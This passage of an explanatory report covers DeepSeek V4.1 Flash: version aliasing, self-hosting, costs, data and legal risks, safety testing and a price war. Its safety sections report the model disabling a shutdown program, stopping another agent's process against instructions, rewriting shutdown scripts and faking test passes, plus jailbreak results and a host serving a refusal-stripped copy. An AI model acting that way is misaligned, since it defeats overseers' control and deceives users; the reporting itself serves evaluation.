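The claim about performance is mostly right for agent work but too broad. V4 Pro still scored higher on difficult science questions and on recalling facts. A model that is better on average can also fail at a particular job that the old one did reliably. According to Caixin's *DeepSeek发V4.1-Flash取代V4-Pro 价格下调* (2026), developers objected that DeepSeek should not decide for its users whether to switch models. DataNorth AI pointed out that companies with products built on V4 Pro had four days to prepare for a change they had not chosen. That is very little time for a company that has to retest a workflow, and perhaps get it approved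 again, before using a different model.

DeepSeek confirms the reversal in the 10 September entry of its change log. The company now says V4 Pro will remain available after 14 September "in response to user demand", with billing unchanged, and promises further notice of any changes. But the old plan was still in DeepSeek's launch announcement in late November, so a customer who read only that page would have been misinformed.

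V4 Pro has stayed in service since then. It appears in the outage reports from October and November, and the change log had no further notice about it up to 13 November. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) also lists it at its old prices. The separate V4 Pro rates that 金融界 published on 19 September therefore still applied, and the session of 100 calls still costs V4 Pro customers $0.77 off-peak.

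The developer who got unusually good results from the V4 Pro name in November was probably not using V4.1 Flash, since DeepSeek had withdrawn its plan to send those requests there. If DeepSeek was quietly testing V4.1 Pro under the old name, some of its paying customers were part of the test.

DeepSeek gave V4 Flash customers no such reprieve. It retired that model on 10 September and has since sent requests for it to V4.1 Flash.

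### One name, four models

A company that wrote `deepseek-v4-flash` into its software in April and never touched it again has used four different models:

| From | Model behind the name | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4 Flash, preview | – |
| 31 July | V4-Flash-0731 | New weights, same design |
| 10 September | V4.1 Flash | New design, image input, new prices |
| 17 October | Flash-1017 | New weights, same design |

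DeepSeek calls the current arrangement for the old name temporary, so software that uses that name may stop working. Using `deepseek-flash` avoids that problem, but the model behind the name can still change. When DeepSeek released Flash-1017, it told customers to keep using the same name, at the same price, to get the latest model.

DeepSeek has been moving existing API names to new models for years. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Pro API Update Adds Responses API Support* (2026) reports that V4-Pro-0813 took over the name `deepseek-v4-pro` in August. Between December 2024 and April 2026, the older name `deepseek-chat` referred to seven models in turn.

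Flash-1017 is a fairly harmless example. It scores higher than the September version on all ten tests that DeepSeek lists for both. But an average can rise while results on some tasks get worse. On DeepSWE, the score rose from 74.2 to 77.0 per cent. The new version might solve everything the old one solved, plus another 2.8 per cent of the tasks. Or it might fail at tasks that the old one solved more or less reliably, up to 23 per cent of the total, and make up for this on others. DeepSeek doesn't publish results for each task, so a customer can't tell which is closer to the truth.

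Changes in style can cause trouble too. Flash-1017 writes shorter answers, which saves money, but a program that expects a particular heading or a full explanation may no longer find it. By contrast, when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, it warned that the new version might use more tokens on complex problems, which could raise a company's bill even at the same price per token.

New weights should also make the existing cache useless to Flash-1017, because the September version calculated the stored keys and values with its own weights. A company with an agent in the middle of a long session on 17 October would have had to pay the full input rate once for the agent's whole record. For 200,000 tokens, that is three cents off-peak, or a fifth of the cost of the 100-call session.

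### How to hold on to a version

A fixed version name, such as one with a date in it, is meant to refer to the same weights for as long as it works. An alias is a name that switches to each new model. Inferse's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Latest* (2026) describes an alias that includes the word "latest", which indicates that the model will change. `deepseek-flash` is also an alias, but nothing in its name indicates this.

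DeepSeek's change log lists no dated name for V4.1 Flash on the company's own API. The nearest precedent is V3.2-Speciale, an experimental model released in December 2025 with its own address, which included an expiry date two weeks after the release.

OpenRouter offers a dated name, `deepseek-v4.1-flash-1017`, but it is reliable only if the host answering the request runs that version. OpenRouter notes that DeepSeek serves this version as `deepseek-flash`, so once DeepSeek updates that name, requests for the October version will have to go to a different host. A customer who needs the exact version should ask the host which weights it is running and whether it will announce changes.

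Open weights make such hosts possible. In early October, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page from the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed 22 providers of V4 Pro's August version. If DeepSeek had gone ahead with its plan, customers could have kept their model by moving to one of these providers, an option they would not have had with a closed model. They would not have kept their prices or cached text.

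The same weights can behave differently from host to host because some hosts compress a model further to save memory. ModelIndex.ai lists a four-bit format for one provider of V4 Pro and no format for several others.

A company that moves from DeepSeek's API to its own server can accidentally make the model reason less, because the same effort setting has different values. On the API, "high" means an effort of 75 out of 100 and "low" means 50. In the prompt software that comes with the open weights, and so in vLLM, "high" means 50 and "low" means 25. A company that doesn't know this may blame the hardware or the compression. Sending the number instead of the word keeps the effort the same.

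Yotta Labs advises keeping the model's name in a settings file, where it is easy to change, and having a set of tests that runs in minutes. The 60 tasks a company used to choose the model would work well as these tests. It makes sense for companies using `deepseek-flash` to run a few of them every day, because DeepSeek may change the model without asking customers.

### What a company needs to run it

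The 511 GB download includes 279 GB for the experts and 197 GB for Engram's tables. Most of the rest is scales for the compressed numbers. vLLM's stated minimum memory is 614 GB if everything is stored on the chips, a fifth more than the download to leave working space.

Fewer chips are enough with Engram in ordinary memory. Yotta Labs estimated from the size of the files that a company would need eight chips in practice, and advised against planning for four H200s until someone had published a working setup. vLLM has since done so:

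| Chip | Fewest chips in vLLM's guide |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, B300, GB200, GB300 | 2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4 |
| AMD MI355X | 2 |
| AMD MI325X | 2, though vLLM recommends 4 |
| AMD MI300X | 4 |
| Nvidia GB300 workstation | 1, with some experts in ordinary memory as well |

Two MI300X chips are not enough. In a test, vLLM ended up 13.5 GiB short before it had stored any context at all.

vLLM's guide doesn't cover Huawei's Ascend chips, although DeepSeek also runs the model on them. A company that owns Ascend chips will need help from Huawei, DeepSeek or another supplier.

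A company that follows the guide needs vLLM 0.31.0 or later, or for some AMD chips a newer test build. The most important settings are:

- `--tensor-parallel-size 4` splits the model across four chips.
- `--engram-config '{"cpu_offload":true}'` puts Engram's tables in ordinary memory.
- `--tokenizer-mode deepseek_v41` turns conversations into the form the model expects.
- `--tool-call-parser deepseek_v41` and `--reasoning-parser deepseek_v41` separate tool requests and reasoning from the answer.
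- `--language-model-only` leaves out the part that reads images, which makes more room for the cache.

DSpark is optional, and SGLang's guide leaves it off for maximum throughput.

vLLM's measurements are for the September weights. Flash-1017 has the same size and design and takes the same command with a different model name, but vLLM has not repeated the tests on it.

Reasoning is on by default, with effort set to 50. If a program sets a low limit on output length, the model can reach it while still reasoning and return an empty answer. vLLM warns that this looks like a broken model but isn't.

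### The missing chat template

A model reads a single stream of tokens, so software has to convert a conversation into that stream, with markers that show who is speaking and where a tool's result begins. Most open-weight models come with a chat template for this, a small file in Jinja, a standard format that many programs can read.

V4.1 Flash came without a Jinja template. DataNorth AI noted at the release that developers had to use DeepSeek's Python script or its new toolkit in the Rust programming language instead. Flash-1017 has no template either. This no longer matters much for vLLM, where the tokenizer setting above does the same job, but it can still matter for smaller programs that look for the template in the download. If such a program falls back on a generic format, the model may well produce fluent text and still do worse, particularly when using tools, because it writes tool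 requests in its own format rather than the more usual JSON.

### Does compression make it worse?

The published weights are already compressed, with four bits per number for the experts and eight for most of the rest. vLLM doesn't list a less compressed version, so outsiders have nothing to compare the published one with. DeepSeek's scores should already include any loss from compression.

HelixML wanted to run two copies of the model on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 chips, so that it could test or restart one while the other kept working. Each copy would get four chips, which together hold 382 GiB, but the weights take up 475 GiB. Storing Engram in four bits instead of eight would save about 91 GiB, which would still leave no memory free to run the model. HelixML decided to wait for a version of 300 to 320 GiB, or for a tested way to store Engram elsewhere.

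Moving Engram to ordinary memory, as vLLM now does on other chips, would leave about 292 GiB, which would meet that target without compression. But vLLM's guide has no settings for the RTX PRO 6000. Neither HelixML nor vLLM gives test scores for a smaller version of the model, so the loss in quality is unknown. A company that uses a smaller version should test it as if it were a new model.

### The offer to customers with 2,000 GPUs

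At the end of its launch announcement, DeepSeek invited anyone planning a deployment with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch, but it gave no further details. For comparison, DeepSeek served all its users in early 2025 with about 1,800 chips on average.

At that size, a company can copy the way DeepSeek runs the model. Some chips only process images, others only process prompts, and others only generate answers, so the operator can add chips to whichever group is falling behind. The storage cluster would hold the persistent cache. Having many customers also keeps the chips evenly busy.

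A small installation has few of these advantages. vLLM's figures for the GB300 workstation show how much the number of users matters. With one user, it writes 90.5 tokens per second. With 16 users, it writes about 420 in total, and each user gets about 26. Suppose the workstation cost as much per hour as a rented B300, $5.84. A million output tokens would then cost about $18 with one user and $3.90 with 16, compared with $0.60 to $1.20 at DeepSeek. (The workstation is slower than a normal server because it keeps some of the experts in ordinary memory.)

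By contrast, vLLM describes a benchmark setup that serves 10,888 simulated clients on 64 GB300 chips, or 170 per chip. Half the chips read prompts and half write answers. vLLM's recommended settings for a pair of MI355X chips go up to 32 clients, or 16 per chip, and most of those clients have to wait their turn. The comparison is rough because the chips and speeds differ, but most of the tenfold difference per chip probably comes from scale.

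### When does renting chips pay off?

Renting pays off when the rent is lower than the hosted bill would have been. For a month of 730 hours,

break-even sessions = chips × hourly rent × 730 / hosted price per session

Renting two B300 chips from Spheron at $5.84 an hour each costs $8,526 a month. DeepSeek charges an average of $0.181 for the 100-call session if a company's work is spread evenly around the clock. Renting therefore breaks even at about 47,000 sessions a month, or 955 billion tokens at 20.3 million per session.

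The table also includes DeepInfra, where the same session costs $1.38 at standard rates. This is the more relevant price for a company that doesn't want to send its data to China.

| Rented chips | Rent per month | Break-even with DeepSeek, tokens per month | Break-even with DeepInfra, tokens per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MI355X | $6,877 | 770 billion | 101 billion |
| 2 B300 | $8,526 | 955 billion | 125 billion |
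| 4 H200 | $16,089 | 1,802 billion | 237 billion |

If each programmer runs ten such sessions a day, 22 days a month, two B300 chips cost the same as DeepSeek's service when a company has about 214 programmers, and the same as DeepInfra's when it has about 28.

The chips also have to be able to do that much work. At the speeds Leng and colleagues measured on the GB200, a similar chip, each session takes about 158 seconds of one chip's time. Two chips could then handle about 33,000 sessions a month, too few to match DeepSeek's price even running constantly. SemiAnalysis's cost figures for November suggest a capacity of about 160,000 sessions, in which case the chips would need to be busy about 29 per cent of the time to match DeepSeek's price. The November figures reflect careful tuning for a benchmark, and a company's first attempt is unlikely to do as well.

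Matching a hosted service's price is harder for a company that uses its chips only during office hours. At eight hours a day on 22 days a month, it uses them for 176 of the 730 hours it pays for. To match DeepSeek's price, it would have to fit 267 sessions into each of those working hours. Two B300 chips couldn't handle that many on either estimate, but on both they could handle the 35 an hour needed to match DeepInfra's. Renting chips only for the working day would help, although the model takes time to load. On the workstation, a restart took about 7 minutes, and the first start with new settings took up to 90 minutes.

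Running the server also costs more than the rent. An engineer who spends 20 hours a week on it at $60 an hour adds $5,200 a month, which raises the break-even volume by 61 per cent. A second server, to cover failures and test new versions, doubles the rent.

The break-even number of tokens depends heavily on the kind of work, so a company may prefer to look at its monthly bill instead. If it pays DeepSeek less than about $8,500 a month, renting two B300 chips can't save it money. It may still want its own server to keep data in-house or to keep using a version it has tested.

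## What are the security, privacy and legal risks?

A company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its text to China, where DeepSeek may use it to improve its models. Running the downloaded weights elsewhere avoids this, but the model still sometimes ignores limits when it works as an agent. Companies that sell to the US government may be unable to use the model either way.

### What DeepSeek does with customers' data

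DeepSeek (2026) says in its privacy policy, last updated on 10 February, that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China. According to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*, the December 2024 version didn't mention where the data went, and the February 2025 version said that users' data might be stored on servers in China.

DeepSeek keeps what customers type for as long as they have an account. Its cache also keeps a processed form of each prompt for days. DeepSeek may share personal data with law enforcement and other public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Many AI companies reserve a similar right, but DeepSeek answers mainly to Chinese authorities, and Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work.

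DeepSeek (2026) says in its terms of use of 27 March that it may use inputs and outputs to improve its technology after removing anything that identifies a person. Customers can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". The terms cover both the app and the API, but don't specify whether this setting applies to API requests. Removing personal details also does little to protect confidential text such as source code or a product plan. A company with such material should get a written answer from DeepSeek about the API setting before sending it.

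The app and the API raise different legal problems for Europeans. When someone in the EU types into the app, the data go straight to a Chinese company. IAPP contrasts this with the usual case, in which a European office collects the data first and then exports them. DeepSeek has appointed a representative for the EU and the UK, but regulators have less power over a company that has no office there.

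A European company that puts its customers' personal data into API requests is responsible for exporting that data, so it needs a legal basis for sending it to China, which the EU doesn't recognise as offering equivalent protection. The company also has to inform its users, because DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover people who use apps that other companies build on the API. In the same policy, DeepSeek tells its own customers not to submit sensitive personal data, such as health information.

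### Which governments restrict DeepSeek?

On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already had. The department didn't publish the order until October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). China objected to the restrictions, according to China Daily (*China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek*, 2026).

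The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). This would probably include a product that runs V4.1 Flash on American servers, even though it sends no data to China. It might also include software that a coding agent wrote with the model. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to their national security systems. A company that sells software to a civilian agency should ask the agency before running the model in its product or using it to write the code.

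Most of the earlier restrictions date from the weeks after R1 made DeepSeek famous, and some may have changed since:

- South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, because of its data collection and possible leaks.
- Italy, Taiwan and Australia also blocked or banned the app on government devices, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. In the United States, NASA and the Navy told their employees not to use it.
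- Texas, New York and Virginia introduced restrictions for their state governments, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported. Virginia's also applies to contractors who use state equipment and to anyone on a state wireless network.

### What changes when someone else runs the weights?

Where a user's text goes depends on the host, the serving software and any tools the agent uses. The model's weights are only numbers and can't send data anywhere by themselves.

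| Concern | DeepSeek's service | Another host | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored in China | Yes | Only if the host stores it there | Only if the machines are there |
| Text used for training | Possible | Depends on the host's terms | Only if the company chooses to |
| US order to civilian agencies | Applies | Probably applies | Probably applies |
| Safety filters around the model | DeepSeek's choice | The host's choice | The company has to add them |
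| Weaknesses in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using another host also carries security risks. On 8 November, an intruder at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open-weight models, replaced V4.1 Flash in part of its service with a copy modified to stop refusing requests. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* says that customers received responses from this copy for just over two days. The company found no evidence that the intruder had recorded any of the customers' text.

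The copy did as well as the original on a science test and an agent test, so a customer running normal quality checks would probably have missed the swap. A few requests that the model should refuse would have revealed it, so a company that relies on a host could add some to its daily tests.

### Does the model refuse harmful requests?

When investigating the incident, Prime Intellect measured how often both versions refused the requests in three standard sets of harmful prompts:

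| Test | V4.1 Flash refused | Modified copy refused |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The original model refuses most of these requests, at least when nobody tries to trick it. But the intruder didn't need to build the modified copy, because anyone could already download it. Refusals therefore offer little protection against someone who runs the model on their own machines.

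Users of a hosted service can't change the model's weights, but they can try to get around its refusals by rewording their requests, which is called jailbreaking. The available jailbreaking tests are of V4 Pro, not V4.1 Flash. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the April version's safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts. The test covered cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged.

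Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the August version, V4-Pro-0813, substantially safer than the April version. However, the August version's safety scores still fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to it. Filters outside the model recovered 18 to 47 points. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no say in the findings, and Concordia AI designed the tests.

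CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also evaluated V4 Pro in April and put its abilities about eight months behind the best models. It doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of V4.1 Flash, which could resist attacks better or worse than V4 Pro. A company that offers V4.1 Flash to the public should assume that some users will get around the model's refusals and should add its own filters.

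### When an agent ignores its limits

An agent can also cause harm without being asked to. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests for this on Flash-1017 in October. When warned that a program was about to shut it down, the model disabled the program in 39 per cent of tests. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it disabled the program in only 2 per cent. During another long task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere.

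Fangcun also found that the model could follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. This is especially dangerous for an agent that reads web pages or emails, because an outsider can hide instructions in them. Flash-1017 did better than earlier V4 models in several other tests, including ones involving blackmail and dangerous tools.

Concordia AI got a similar result for V4-Pro-0813, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without filters and 12 per cent with them. Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested, so the models may behave differently in ordinary work. Fangcun's results may also mix two versions of V4.1 Flash, because it used DeepSeek's public API from 4 to 25 October and the API served the September version until the 17th.

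An explicit instruction helps, but a 2 per cent failure rate is too high for an agent with access to anything important. It is safer to run the agent under an account without permission to change the software that monitors it or shuts it down.

Concordia AI also saw V4-Pro-0813 look for unintended shortcuts, as DeepSeek had seen V4.1 Flash do in training and tests. An agent used at work might, for example, make a failing software test pass without fixing the fault. A company that checks only whether the tests pass would count this as a success.

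### Political censorship and insecure code

None of these tests measured political censorship or the security of the code the model writes. The best-known results on both are from 2025 and apply to much older DeepSeek models.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that R1 and V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Two months later, the security company CrowdStrike reported that about 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote in response to neutral requests had severe security flaws. The share rose to as much as 27 per cent when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject unrelated to the programming, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so the effect came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

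V4.1 Flash may have the same problem. Chinese rules still require public AI services to follow the state's political line, which gives DeepSeek a reason to train its models accordingly. Moving to another host wouldn't undo that training. A company can check by giving the model the same programming tasks with and without a politically sensitive name and running a security scanner on the code. If it uses the model for news, research or teaching, it should also ask the model about the relevant political subjects in each language its users speak.

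### How good is it at hacking?

DeepSeek reports three cybersecurity scores for the September version in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The model scored 88.1 on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, and 62.8 on SEC-Bench Pro, another security test. It scored 15.3 on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn flaws into working attacks. The model is therefore much better at showing that a flaw exists than at exploiting it.

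DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can break into easier targets. Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, reported that it broke into all 11 vulnerable systems in a test by the security company Enclave, and into none of the four systems whose flaws Enclave had fixed. The runs that counted cost $4.65 in total, or about 42 cents per break-in. In five cases, the model got in by a route the test's designers hadn't planned. Enclave sells AI security products, so it has an interest in striking results, but it reviewed every successful attack.

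Real targets are harder, because they have defenders and the attacker doesn't know in advance that a flaw exists. Concordia AI found that V4-Pro-0813 could help people find and exploit flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. V4.1 Flash is the better agent in most of DeepSeek's tests, so this limit may not fully apply to it.

### Should DeepSeek have released the weights?

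The case for releasing such a model is that defenders can use it too. A company can search its own code for flaws without sharing the code, and a small company can afford to do so often. DeepSeek also argues that open weights speed up research and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them afterward. A hosting company can close an attacker's account or add a filter, but neither affects a copy on the attacker's own machine. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, calls China's advanced AI systems "a serious and growing threat" to US national security, and notes that at least seven Chinese developers now release capable models with open weights. That also weakens the case for withholding any one model,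 since an attacker could use another.

Cheap hacking models will probably help defenders more than attackers where organisations install fixes quickly. If a search for flaws costs less than a dollar, defenders will spend most of their time testing and installing fixes, which attackers don't have to do. Attackers should therefore gain most where old software stays in use for years. None of the tests above shows whether V4.1 Flash has led to more real attacks.

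DeepSeek has since become more cautious about releases. Under a policy it published on 3 December, a model needs separate approvals for the hosted service and for the release of its weights. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes restrictions on releasing weights. The policy came too late to affect V4.1 Flash, but a company that plans to run V4.1 Pro on its own servers can't be sure that DeepSeek will release the weights.

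### Did DeepSeek train on American models' answers?

On 8 September, two days before the release, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms…*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

The same week, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of passing millions of their users' requests to its Claude models to collect training data, according to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026). If this is true, DeepSeek also has a privacy problem, because it sent some users' text to an American company, apparently without telling them.

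The Chinese government rejected the allegations and warned of retaliation. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals…* (2026). A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, instead criticised Anthropic's own use of data. The piece, carried in 凤凰网's *3年13次修改用户隐私协议，Anthropic将全球用户数据交给美情报机构* (2026), says that Anthropic analysed about 200 million exchanges for its report. It also claims that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to give users' data to US intelligence agencies without a legal process. Even if true, that claim has no bearing on whether DeepSeek trained on Claude's answers.

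DeepSeek openly used distillation to train V4.1 Flash, but its method requires detailed probabilities from the teacher models, which closed models' APIs generally don't provide, so the teachers were probably DeepSeek's own models. The public evidence doesn't show whether DeepSeek also used answers from American models. If it did, it more likely used them at an earlier stage, as examples to imitate.

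Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. If DeepSeek breached those terms, the dispute would be between it and those two companies. A company that only uses V4.1 Flash isn't a party to those contracts. The larger risk for users is that the US government responds with new sanctions or a wider ban, which could force them to change models at short notice. DeepSeek's own terms explicitly allow customers to train other models on its outputs.

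### What the licence and the contract cover

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the weights. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the copyright notice and licence text. A company can adapt the model without publishing the result, and doesn't owe DeepSeek a fee however much it earns.

The licence gives no guarantee that the model works or is safe, and it rules out claims against DeepSeek for damage. DeepSeek also doesn't promise to defend users if a publisher claims that the model reproduces the publisher's text, or if someone claims a patent on part of the design. Some hosts and closed-model companies offer business customers this protection, so a company that needs it can compare contracts. The licence doesn't exempt anyone from privacy law or government bans.

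Customers of DeepSeek's service have a contract, but it offers little more protection. The terms limit DeepSeek's liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Because the model is so cheap, this limit is low. A company that ran 10,000 of the 100-call sessions in a year at off-peak rates would have paid $1,500. If DeepSeek leaked all of that company's code, the company could recover no more than $1,500, unless the applicable law overrides the limit.

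The terms also give customers duties that a company running the weights itself under the MIT licence doesn't have. Customers must label AI-generated content when they publish it, and have a person review outputs used for important decisions about people, such as hiring, credit or housing. If they break the terms, they must compensate DeepSeek for certain third-party claims. A company running the weights itself may still have similar duties under its own country's law.

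## Did the release intensify the price war between Chinese and American developers?

The release probably intensified the price war, but mainly among the cheapest models, and the price war was already under way. OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model by 80 per cent six weeks before the release. Twelve days after the release, it cut that price again by roughly half, making the model cheaper than V4.1 Flash for new input and output. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned DeepSeek in the reasons it gave for its cuts.

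### Price changes from June to September

Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) reported a wave of price cuts as early as 15 June. Large companies and startups, unhappy about their rising AI bills, were turning to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) listed most of the American changes that followed. The last column applies the rates to the 100-call agent session from the section on prices. Where a company released a new model, the column compares it with the one it replaced.

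| Date | Change | Bill for 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 per cent | $2.80 → $0.56 |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes Claude Sonnet 5's launch discount permanent | $5.40, unchanged |
| Mid-August | Google releases Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price | – |
| 17 August | DeepSeek raises its prices (V4 Flash, off-peak) | $0.11 → $0.25 |
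| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol | $14.00 → $10.80 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, with cached input 75 per cent cheaper | $27.00 → $12.00 |
| **10 September** | **DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash (off-peak)** | **$0.25 → $0.15** |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | $13.50 → $6.80 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | $10.80 → $5.40 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Luna | $0.56 → $0.27 |
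| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol, with cached input 50 per cent cheaper | $5.40 → $3.40 |

The Google entry comes from CCTV Finance's *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (2026). The companies announced some of these prices as temporary. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described the August price of Sol as promotional and guaranteed only until 21 November.

OpenAI announced the Luna cut the day before DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731, so it wasn't reacting to that model's success, though it may have been reacting to the models DeepSeek released in April. Woolf reproduces an OpenAI chart of quality against cost per task and notes that Luna would have lost to V4 Pro on it without the cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also reported that cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Such cuts often come months after a launch,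 but Axios reported that this one came after three weeks.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to efficiency. It says GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped reduce serving costs by 20 per cent, and that Sol's experiments made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. Together, these gains would account for a price cut of about 30 per cent, so the rest of the 80 per cent cut must have come from other savings or a lower margin.

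### DeepSeek and Luna

Luna is the American model closest in price to DeepSeek's Flash models. In early August, V4-Flash-0731 scored one point below Luna on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The next table shows how the price gap between them changed, again for the session of 100 calls.

| From | DeepSeek Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek Flash, peak | OpenAI Luna | Luna's price relative to off-peak |
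|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | $0.11 | $0.11 | $2.80 | 25 times |
| 30 July | $0.11 | $0.11 | $0.56 | 5 times |
| 17 August | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.56 | 2.2 times |
| 10 September | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.56 | 3.7 times |
| 22 September | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.27 | 1.8 times |

Most of the price gap closed before V4.1 Flash existed, partly because DeepSeek raised its own prices. At the rates on DeepSeek's August price page, new input cost more on V4 Flash ($0.22 off-peak, $0.44 at peak) than on Luna ($0.20), and output also cost more at peak.

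DeepSeek's September price cut made its model cheaper than Luna again outside peak hours, so DeepSeek may have been responding to OpenAI. The company said only that the new model was cheaper to serve and that it was passing on the savings. On 22 September, OpenAI became cheaper again for new input and output. During Chinese working hours, even the cache-heavy session now costs slightly less on GPT-6 Luna.

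The table assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an average task in Artificial Analysis' index cost $0.03 on V4-Flash-0731 and $0.05 on Luna after the July cut. This gap is much smaller than the factor of five for the session. At its original price, Luna would have cost about $0.25 per task.

### What competitors charged in September

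*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) lists rates compiled from the companies' own price pages on 22 September. The table combines this list with a similar one Franzen published on the day V4.1 Flash came out and with Woolf's cached rates. Prices are per million tokens, and a dash means none of these sources gives a cached rate.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
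|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Muse Spark, "Contributor" rate | – | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 Flash | – | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Flash, listed on 22 September | – | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna, from 22 September | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak** | **$0.003** | **$0.15** | **$0.60** |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak** | **$0.006** | **$0.30** | **$1.20** |
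| MiniMax-M3 | – | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Google Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | – | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | – | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | – | $2 | $6 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol, from 22 September | $0.20 | $2 | $10 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3 | $15 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September | $0.20 | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.25 | $10 | $50 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | $1 | $10 | $50 |

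On the day DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Meta's Contributor rate and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash were already cheaper for new input and output. The Contributor rate presumably comes with conditions, since Meta's standard rate for the same models is about 12 times as high for input and 21 times as high for output.

DeepSeek's price advantage was mainly in cached input, for which its off-peak rate is less than a third of GPT-6 Luna's. The session of 100 calls would cost less on MiMo-V2.5 Flash than on V4.1 Flash off-peak only if Xiaomi charged less than $0.005 for cached input, which is a twentieth of its rate for new input.

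DeepSeek's competitors have also started to give larger discounts on cached input. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal input rate for it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol charge a twentieth and Fable 5.1 a fortieth, compared with a fiftieth at DeepSeek. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 nine days before V4.1 Flash, when DeepSeek was charging about a thirtieth. DeepSeek had charged a fiftieth from late April until it raised prices in August. If American companies were copying DeepSeek, they probably started with its spring prices.

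### Did DeepSeek cause the later cuts?

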